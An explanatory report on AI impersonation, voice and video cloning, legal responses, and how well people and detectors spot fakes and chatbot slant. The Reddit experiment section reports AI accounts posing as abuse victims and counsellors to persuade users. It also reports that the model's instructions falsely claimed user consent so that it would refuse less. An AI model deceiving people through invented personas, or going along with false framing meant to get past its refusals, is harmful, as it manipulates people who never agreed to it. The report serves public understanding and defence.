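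Meta's rules banned direct impersonation of public figures but allowed labelled parody. According to The Annapurna Express' *Meta created flirty chatbots of Taylor Swift, other celebrities without permission*, the company acknowledged that the celebrity bots broke its policies and blamed weak enforcement. It deleted about a dozen of them before the story appeared. By then, three bots, including the two of Swift, had recorded more than 10 million interactions. Another bot imitated a 16-year-old actor. Parody is a weak excuse for a bot that flirts in a singer's name, since the bot doesn't have to comment on her or make fun of her.

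In *Grammarly Suit Flags Right Of Publicity As Key AI Issue*, Schneider describes Expert Review, a $12-a-month feature that the writing software company Grammarly launched in August 2025. Subscribers uploaded their writing and received comments under the names of Stephen King, Neil deGrasse Tyson and dozens of working journalists. Grammarly chose the names, and none of these people had agreed to take part. The company described the feedback as "inspired" by them, but every comment was still a kind of false attribution because it put advice under the name of someone who had never read the text.

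The journalist Julia Angwin, one of those named, sued Grammarly's parent company on 11 March 2026 for more than $5 million on behalf of everyone affected. Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities* reports that Grammarly has withdrawn the feature.

### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

An AI persona can deceive people without imitating a specific person. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The accounts didn't disclose that a model wrote the comments. In some, the model posed as a person speaking from experience, such as a rape victim, a counsellor for abuse survivors or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

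For some comments, a second model guessed the poster's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from their history, so that the first model could tailor its argument. The instructions also falsely stated that the people the model was addressing had given informed consent, which made the model less likely to refuse.

The forum's members can award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind, and the researchers used these awards to measure persuasion. In their draft paper, they reported that the AI comments earned deltas at three to six times the human rate. That result deserves some caution because the researchers never formally published it, and a delta records what someone was willing to say in a friendly forum that day. The comparison also can't separate the quality of the arguments from the effect of the invented biographies. A comment from a supposed abuse counsellor may persuade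 people because they think it rests on experience.

The forum's rules required people to disclose AI-written comments. Its moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers told them afterwards, and complained to the university. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The researchers replied that they had checked each comment for harm before posting it, and that the risk of AI persuasion was important enough to study under real conditions. The objection is that the people who argued with these accounts never had the chance to refuse. A propagandist would not have told the moderators, so this one disclosed case doesn't show how common such accounts are.

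### How a short recording becomes a reusable voice

Developers train a voice-cloning model on recordings of many speakers and transcripts of what they said. The model learns to represent the words separately from the speaker's manner of speaking. When it receives a new recording of someone, it converts features such as pitch, tone and accent into numbers that describe the voice. It can then combine those numbers with any text to generate speech the person never recorded.

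The short sample is enough because the model has already learned how people generally pronounce words and has to learn only how this speaker differs. Some systems need just a few seconds of audio. The user can save the description of the voice and apply it to new sentences indefinitely. Video software similarly separates a person's appearance from their expression and movements, so an actor's movements can animate someone else's face.

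Two American voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, allege that the voice software company Lovo used their voices to make clones and sold them. Loeb & Loeb's *Lehrman v. Lovo Inc* (2025) explains that people later revealed to be Lovo employees hired the actors through the freelance site Fiverr in 2019 and 2020. Cloning software needs only a recording, so it can copy the voice of someone who agreed to be recorded but not cloned.

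Companies that sell voice-cloning tools usually forbid cloning someone without consent, but they may enforce this only by having the user tick a box. Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, examined six such products in 2025 and found that four, including Lovo's, had no effective technical barrier to cloning without consent. Asking the speaker to read out a new sentence is a stronger check, because an impostor with only old recordings can't easily produce that sentence in the person's voice.

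In June 2025, an impostor used a cloned voice to pose as the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio. According to a State Department cable reported by The Washington Post, the impostor opened an account on the messaging app Signal under the display name "Marco.Rubio@state.gov". The impostor contacted three foreign ministers, an American governor and a member of Congress, and left voice messages for at least two of them. Officials believed the aim was to get information or access to accounts, and one said the attempts had failed.

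Live video can be faked too. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong received a message about a secret transaction and suspected fraud. The employee then joined a video call with what appeared to be the chief financial officer and several colleagues, all of them fake. Reassured, the employee transferred HK$200 million (about $25 million). The fraud worked because the call seemed to be independent confirmation of the message.

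Official figures don't show how much money people lose to cloned voices and faces. The US Federal Trade Commission received reports of $2.95 billion in losses to impostor scams in 2024, but that total includes scams carried out through ordinary phone calls, emails and text messages. Victims often can't tell whether the voice they heard was synthetic, so any claim about AI's share of the total needs other evidence. Many victims also never report their losses.

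### Laws on impersonation in the United States

American law on AI impersonation depends mostly on the impostor's purpose. Using a cloned voice to steal money is fraud, as it would be if a person imitated the voice. Since April 2024, a Federal Trade Commission rule has also prohibited people from posing as government agencies or businesses for commercial gain. That same year, the Federal Communications Commission decided that a law restricting automated calls with artificial voices covers AI-generated voices. That decision may not cover a message sent to a foreign minister on Signal.

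State laws cover the commercial use of someone's identity. Angwin's suit relies on sections 50 and 51 of New York's Civil Rights Law, which restrict the use of a person's name, picture or voice for advertising or trade without written consent. In July 2025, the ruling in *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc* (Oetken, 2025) let the two voice actors proceed with claims under New York law and for breach of contract, but dismissed their federal trademark claims and most of their copyright claims. Copyright in a sound recording protects that particular recording, and a clone that speaks new sentences doesn't copy it. Tennessee extended its protection to voices in 2024, and its law can also reach companies whose tools exist mainly to make unauthorised copies.

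Since January 2026, California has addressed the problem of Emilie more directly by barring AI systems from using titles or wording that imply a licensed health professional is providing the care. This rule is easier to apply than Pennsylvania's because a court can look at what the chatbot called itself without deciding whether software can practise medicine.

The Take It Down Act, which Congress passed in 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of real people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. A broader federal bill, the NO FAKES Act, would give everyone a right over digital copies of their own voice and likeness, with exceptions for news, commentary and parody. Civil liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation object that platforms would remove lawful jokes along with fakes,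 because deleting a clip is safer than judging whether an exception applies.

### European law and the objection from satire

European countries already protect people's names, images and voices through privacy and personality rights, which apply to AI without a new statute. Vetrugno notes that a Hamburg court used personality rights against a chatbot's fabrication in September 2025. In August 2025, a Berlin court awarded €4,000 to Manfred Lehmann, the German voice of Bruce Willis, after a YouTuber used an AI imitation of his voice in political videos. The EU's AI Act also requires disclosure that content or a conversation is artificial, with lighter requirements for evident satire and art. Denmark's government went further in 2025 and proposed a right against realistic imitations of a person's face and voice, with an exception for satire.

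The YouTuber in Berlin had also argued that his videos were satire. The court was unconvinced, in part because the videos promoted his online shop and didn't make fun of Lehmann, whose voice only made them more attractive. That distinction seems workable, because satirists need to imitate the person they are mocking but can usually mock a politician without using an unrelated actor's voice.

American courts give satire more room. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that a public figure couldn't recover damages for a parody that no reasonable reader would take as fact. In 2024, Christopher Kohls posted a mock campaign advertisement in which a cloned voice of Kamala Harris insulted her own candidacy. California then restricted deceptive AI content about elections and required labels on parody, and Kohls sued. A federal judge blocked most of the law that year and struck it down in 2025. A disclosure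 rule can amount to a ban if the label is too large, and the one required for Kohls's video would have filled the screen.

Kohls's advertisement and the Rubio messages used much the same technology, but the advertisement's audience could tell from its content that it was a joke, while the foreign ministers who received the Rubio messages had no such clue. A law aimed at deception, such as one that requires proof that the impostor meant people to believe the fake, would cover the Rubio messages and largely leave the advertisement alone. It would be weaker against a satirical clip that someone else reposts as genuine, because the clip's maker did not mean people to believe it.

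Security Management reports that the Munich court denied free-speech protection to AI Overviews because an algorithm produces them. But users have an interest in accurate answers about powerful people. If every error about a named person risks a fine and refusing to answer carries no penalty, a company may stop its chatbot from discussing that person at all, including things they really did.

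## Why false answers and impersonation are hard to detect

Courts can act on a cloned voice or an invented quotation only after somebody has noticed it. People miss many AI-made voices, faces and videos, and software that catches fakes from one generator often misses those from another. Neither human judgment nor detection software helps much against a chatbot's false answer, because the answer does come from the chatbot.

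### How well people spot fake voices, faces and videos

Researchers need to measure both how many fakes people catch (the hit rate) and how often they call genuine items fake (the false-alarm rate), because someone who calls every recording fake will catch all the fakes without being able to tell them from genuine ones.

For *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), Müller and Choong ran an online game in which 1,768 people made 35,532 judgments about speech clips. Players correctly identified 71.2% of the fakes and 64.1% of the real recordings. In a similar game in 2021, both figures were about 73%. The researchers conclude that people detect fakes about as well as before but have become more suspicious of real speech. That may be right, but some of the real recordings came from newer collections and could have been harder to judge.

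Players did worst on clips from commercial voice services, which an impostor can easily buy, catching 61.3% of them. The game also told players the right answer after each clip, but someone who answers an unexpected phone call gets no such feedback. In a Queen Mary University of London study, listeners accepted cloned voices as real 58% of the time and human voices 62% of the time, according to Speech Technology's *AI Voices Indistinguishable from Human Ones*.

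Fake faces can be even harder to detect. In *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT create invented people to match real photographs, then adjusted the colours and blur so that each pair looked alike. Their 110 participants identified only 20% of the invented faces as computer-generated, but said the same of 38% of the real photographs. A second group judged pictures of celebrities and caught 32% of the fakes. Knowing a celebrity's face well helped people accept the real photographs but did not help them spot the fakes. When the researchers put two photographs labelled as genuine beside each picture, detection rose to 56%.

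Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) report much higher accuracy in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*. They reanalysed answers from 1,667 adults who had taken part in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026). These adults were right 85% of the time, though accuracy fell from 88.5% among people in their twenties to 65.9% among those in their sixties. Both groups of researchers took real faces from the same public collection and used ChatGPT to make fakes. But the 1,667 volunteers had four practice pictures with feedback, and they may have joined because the subject interested them. Kramer and colleagues also removed differences in image quality that could have given the fakes away.

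In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) showed an estimated 118 volunteers, mostly technical students, silent five-second videos of people speaking. The volunteers caught 52.6% of the fakes from seven recent generators. The researchers call this barely above chance, but the volunteers called only 24% of the real clips fake, so they could clearly tell some fakes from real clips. They called one generator's clips fake only 25.2% of the time, about as often as the real ones.

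| Material | Fakes recognised | Genuine items called fake | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voices from 138 systems | 71% | 36% | 35 |
| Cloned voices (Queen Mary) | 42% | 38% | 4 |
| Invented faces, matched to photographs | 20% | 38% | −18 |
| Celebrity faces | 32% | 30% | 2 |
| Celebrity faces beside two genuine photographs | 56% | 38% | 18 |
| Portraits, after practice | 85% | 14% | 70 |
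| Silent video clips | 53% | 24% | 29 |

The details of a test can reverse its result, so a single number for how well people detect fake video would be misleading. Shykula and colleagues found that clips animated from a real photograph were generally harder to recognise as fake than clips made from a written description. In *Synthetic Realities* (2026), however, 87 people recognised 79% of the clips animated from images and only 43% of those made from text.

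Training helps people detect AI-generated faces a little. In *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) spent about five minutes showing people typical flaws, such as a tooth in the exact middle of the mouth. Ordinary participants then caught 51% of synthetic faces, compared with 31% in an untrained group. But they also became more likely to call any face fake, and their overall accuracy was no better than chance. People with exceptional face-recognition skills improved from 41% to 64% and did beat chance. This training will help with newer generators only if their pictures still contain the same flaws.

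### Whether readers can recognise AI text

Most readers are poor at recognising AI text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments in which 4,600 participants judged whether self-descriptions were written by a person or an AI, and were right 50–52% of the time. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of such experiments, includes a study in which 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI-written academic texts and 64% of human ones.

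Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) report in *Can Humans Tell?* that 1,054 participants couldn't distinguish AI news from human news, but this evidence is weaker than it looks. About 98% of the texts were machine-written, so if people saw the texts equally often, only around 46 of the 2,318 judgments were of human writing. The reported totals are also inconsistent, because 2,318 judgments is about two per person and all participants reportedly made at least five.

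People who often write with AI can be much better at recognising AI text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired people to read 300 non-fiction articles and judge whether AI wrote them. The majority vote of five readers who regularly wrote with AI was wrong about only one article, which beat most of the detection software tested. These readers noticed words that AI uses often and subtler habits of style, so AI text from early 2025 contained clues that most readers missed. But recognising machine-written prose doesn't help someone judge a chatbot's answer, because they already know that a machine wrote it.

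### Trust in a conversational chatbot

The Penn State experiment that McVerry describes tested trust in a chatbot's answers. The 477 participants believed they were trying out a health assistant. Each picked a question from a list, and the chatbot answered with false information, such as the claim that ginger can work better than chemotherapy against cancer. S. Shyam Sundar, one of the researchers, suggests that participants trusted conversational answers more because a reply to their exact question seems tailor-made.

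The researchers also varied the warnings and checks users were given. Some saw a small icon warning of possible errors, some had to click a button that checked the answer before they could continue, some could click it if they wished, and some had no such option. Trust fell only among people who clicked. The icon alone didn't lower trust, which is discouraging because many chatbots rely on a similar standing notice.

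Nearly half of the participants used the check when it was offered. Those who chose to click may already have been suspicious, so the compulsory button is the better test of whether checking itself reduces trust. To be useful, a check also has to lead to sound evidence, which a chatbot's own links don't always provide.

### How detection software works

Some text detectors measure how predictable a passage is to a language model. The usual measure is perplexity:

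perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log pᵢ)

Here n is the number of words and pᵢ is the probability the model gave the i-th word. If every word had a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10. Chatbots tend to choose likely words, so low perplexity suggests machine writing.

People can write predictably too. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which seven detectors judged 91 human-written English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI-written, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one detector. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary, the average fell to 11.6%, so AI involvement made the essays look more human. Those detectors are old now. Schnell also cites a detector built for one standardised exam that separated human from AI essays almost perfectly, with no sign of bias against non-native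 writers.

No detector can remove the overlap between the two kinds of writing. If human and AI texts are equally common, the lowest possible average error is:

lowest error = ½ × (1 − TV)

Total variation (TV) measures how much the two sources differ. It is 0 if they produce every text equally often and 1 if no text could come from both. At 0.8, even the best possible detector would be wrong 10% of the time. Longer passages can contain more evidence, but a chatbot's two-sentence reply contains very little.

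To detect fake images, audio and video, developers usually train a neural network on labelled examples of genuine and fake files. The network picks up traces that generators leave, such as odd textures or small inconsistencies between frames, but a new generator may leave different traces.

Shykula and colleagues tested nine video detectors, all trained on an older collection of manipulated faces, on new videos. They scored each detector by how often it rated a random fake as less likely to be real than a random real clip, so 50% is chance. The detector that did best on an established benchmark scored 94.3% on it but 49.8% on the new videos, where none of the nine exceeded 70%. On clips from Grok Imagine, one detector scored 13.6%, so it usually rated the fake as more likely to be real.

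Retraining a detector on newer fakes can help. One detector, retrained on clips from a single open generator, scored above 93% on three of four commercial generators but only 69.9% on the fourth, Kling 3.0. Retraining on a second generator barely changed its average, and retraining on a third lowered it. Developers can't easily predict which examples will prepare a detector for future fakes.

Altering a file can also erase the traces that reveal a fake. *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025) tested image detectors on original files, files sent through online services and re-digitised copies, such as photographs of a screen. One detector caught 90.6% of the original fakes and 91.0% of those sent through online services, but only 0.05% of the re-digitised ones. Another caught about 79% of re-digitised fakes, but it wrongly flagged 38% of re-digitised real images,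 up from 25% of the originals.

Müller and Choong's software for detecting AI-generated voices was right 94.5% of the time, well ahead of their human listeners, but they had trained it partly on internal data. Its accuracy fell to about 84% on two newer families of voice generator. They warn that such detectors generalise poorly to generators they weren't trained on.

### Why most alarms can be false

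Even a good detector can mislead when fakes are rare. Suppose 1% of the videos on a platform are fake, and a detector catches 95% of the fakes and wrongly flags 2% of the genuine videos. Out of 10,000 videos, 100 are fake and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 198 of the 9,900 genuine ones. Only 95 of the 293 flagged videos are fake, or about 32%. In general:

share of flagged items that are fake = b × s / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

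Here b is the share of all items that are fake, s is the share of fakes the detector catches, and f is the share of genuine items it wrongly flags.

The same detector is far more useful where fakes are common. Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026) reports that AI-generated false content makes up nearly a quarter of everything the charity checks. If a quarter of the videos in a fact-checker's queue were fake, and the detector's error rates stayed the same, about 94% of its flags would be right. A fact-checker could therefore use the flags to decide what to examine first, but a platform where fakes are rare would mostly delete genuine videos if it automatically removed everything flagged.

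### Asking a chatbot whether a picture is real

Many chatbots can look at images, so users can ask them whether a portrait is real. Kim and colleagues gave 19 models 198 of the portraits that their human volunteers had judged. None of the 14 models they tested in June 2026 did better than people in their twenties. A month later, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.8%, with real and AI images weighted equally. Claude Fable 5 recognised all 132 AI portraits but called almost a quarter of the real photographs fake.

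Those false alarms matter more outside a test in which half the pictures are fake. The last column applies the arithmetic above to a collection in which 1% are fake:

| Judge | AI portraits recognised | Real photographs called AI | Share of flags that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87% | 1.5% | 37% |
| Adult volunteers | 85% | 14% | 6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 23% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96% | 68% | 1% |

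The models' answers were also unstable. When the researchers changed the labelled examples that came before the question and repeated the test, about one verdict in four changed at least once. The models' explanations did little to show which verdicts were right. Models often mentioned overly smooth skin when they correctly called a picture fake, but they gave the same reason when they wrongly called a real photograph fake. None of the 3,738 explanations expressed uncertainty or relied on intuition, whereas about half of the human volunteers said they had used intuition.

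Chatbots did much worse on video in an earlier test. In January 2026, NewsGuard asked three of them about videos from OpenAI's generator Sora after removing the watermarks. Grok failed to identify them as AI-made 95% of the time, ChatGPT 92.5% and Gemini 78%. The Decoder reports that the test used 20 videos, all based on false claims. ChatGPT's failures show that a chatbot doesn't automatically recognise videos from its own company's generator.

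Full Fact's *Google Lens’s AI overviews shared misleading information about images* (2025) also found that AI summaries in Google's image search failed to recognise problems with at least ten misleading clips, including some that supposedly showed the wars in Ukraine and Gaza. Full Fact had already checked these clips, so reliable information about them existed.

Chatbots did better with the propaganda stories in NPR's test. A chatbot can look up what others have reported about a story, but a newly made video may have no such reports. Users will probably do better by asking who first published a clip and whether anyone has confirmed the event than by asking whether it looks real.

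### Watermarks and provenance records

A mark added when a file is made avoids some of this guesswork. A visible watermark is a logo on the picture that an editor can crop out or paint over. NewsGuard found that Sora put one on all its videos but people could easily remove it. Shykula and colleagues bought clips from four commercial generators through one paid platform and made sure none had a visible mark.

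An invisible watermark is a statistical pattern. In one method for text, a secret key divides the possible next words into two halves at each step, and the text generator picks words from one half slightly more often. Anyone with the key can later count the words from that half. A 200-word passage of ordinary writing should contain about 100, and fewer than one in 50,000 such passages would contain 130 or more. If someone rewrote half of a watermarked passage with 130, the count might fall to 115, which about one in 50 ordinary passages would reach. Image and audio watermarks hide a pattern in the pixels or the sound, and heavy editing can weaken those too.

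A provenance record is signed data attached to a file. The camera or program calculates a short code from the file's contents, then uses a private key to sign the code along with details such as the device and the time. Viewing software recalculates the code and checks the signature. If someone has altered the file since it was signed, the codes won't match. The main standard is C2PA, which Adobe, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI support. Loth and colleagues recommend using such records rather than relying on people to spot fakes.

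Some cameras, phones and image generators attach a record of a file's origin. This record is hard to forge but easy to lose, because a screenshot is a new file without it and many platforms strip attached data on upload. Platforms also often don't show the record to users. In October 2025, The Washington Post uploaded a Sora video to eight large platforms, and only YouTube told users that it was artificial. Because viewers so rarely see these records, a missing one is no evidence that a picture is fake.

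Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide AI generators to mark their output in a machine-readable form, and people who use AI to make a deepfake to disclose it. Publishers must also disclose AI text about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving generators already on the market until February 2027 to add the marks. These rules should make ordinary AI content easier to identify, but people who clone a minister's voice to commit fraud are unlikely to label the recording.

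These marks show where something came from, not whether it is true. Claude wrote the false answers about Le Point, so a perfect watermark would have confirmed their origin without showing that they were false. A genuine, signed photograph of an old flood can mislead people if someone posts it as this week's news. An accurate AI-made diagram would carry the same label as an AI-made fake.

### Why slant is harder to see than error

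Suppose six sound studies have examined a government's housing policy, three with favourable results and three with unfavourable ones. If a chatbot describes all three favourable studies but only one of the unfavourable ones, its answer is slanted, even though a fact-checker could verify every sentence and find no errors. A reader who doesn't know about the other two studies can't tell that the answer leaves them out.

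Search results show rival headlines next to each other, but Full Fact (2026) warns in its annual report that people increasingly receive one synthesised answer instead of weighing the sources themselves, and that AI systems therefore shape how people understand an issue as well as what they see. The user also has no second answer to compare it with, such as the one the chatbot would have given in another language or under last month's system prompt.

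Outsiders usually can't look for the cause in the training data either, so Waight and colleagues had to search for traces of it in the models' output. Even if a company disclosed everything, outsiders would still have to decide what a balanced collection of text would contain, which is difficult.

Researchers can measure slant by testing how chatbots respond to plainly false claims. NewsGuard's *August AI Risk Briefing* reports that Chinese chatbots failed to debunk false claims related to China 53% of the time. This kind of test detects slant severe enough to leave a falsehood uncorrected, but it would not flag the housing answer.

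### Checks that outsiders can make

Asking a chatbot the same question in several languages can reveal a slant that a single answer would not. Waight and colleagues used this method to find that chatbots describe China's government more favourably in Chinese. One pair of answers proves little, since one will often seem slightly more favourable by chance. If there were no real slant, the Chinese answer would be the more favourable one on 15 or more of 20 questions only about 2% of the time. Comparing models from different companies and countries also helps, because a model can be slanted in both languages, as DeepSeek was.

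Changing one detail of a request can similarly expose selective refusals. Liu and colleagues did this by keeping the political activity in a request the same and changing the country, which required no access to the models' training data.

Opening the citations is the best check on a single factual answer. A reader who opened Perplexity's link to the BBC could have spotted the altered union quotation in a minute, and the link behind Claude's Le Point story led to a Pravda site. Penn State's results suggest that users lower their trust when they check, but few people open the links, and answers that use planted pages rarely include a warning that would prompt them to. Readers who open a link also have to judge whether the cited page is reliable.

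Asking a chatbot the same question repeatedly shows whether its answer is stable. The first report in Full Fact's benchmark series, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, concerns chatbots whose answers change from one day to the next. If a chatbot gives a false answer 20% of the time, a single test will miss the problem four times out of five. Five independent attempts have a 67% chance of producing at least one false answer (1 − 0.8⁵). Five identical answers could still all be wrong, particularly if they draw on the same web page.

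Audits that rerun the same questions over months can also catch changes that no single user would notice. The New York Times did this with successive versions of Grok's prompt. Audits need to include requests for summaries and advice, because a model can answer a direct question correctly and still use the false version in a briefing.
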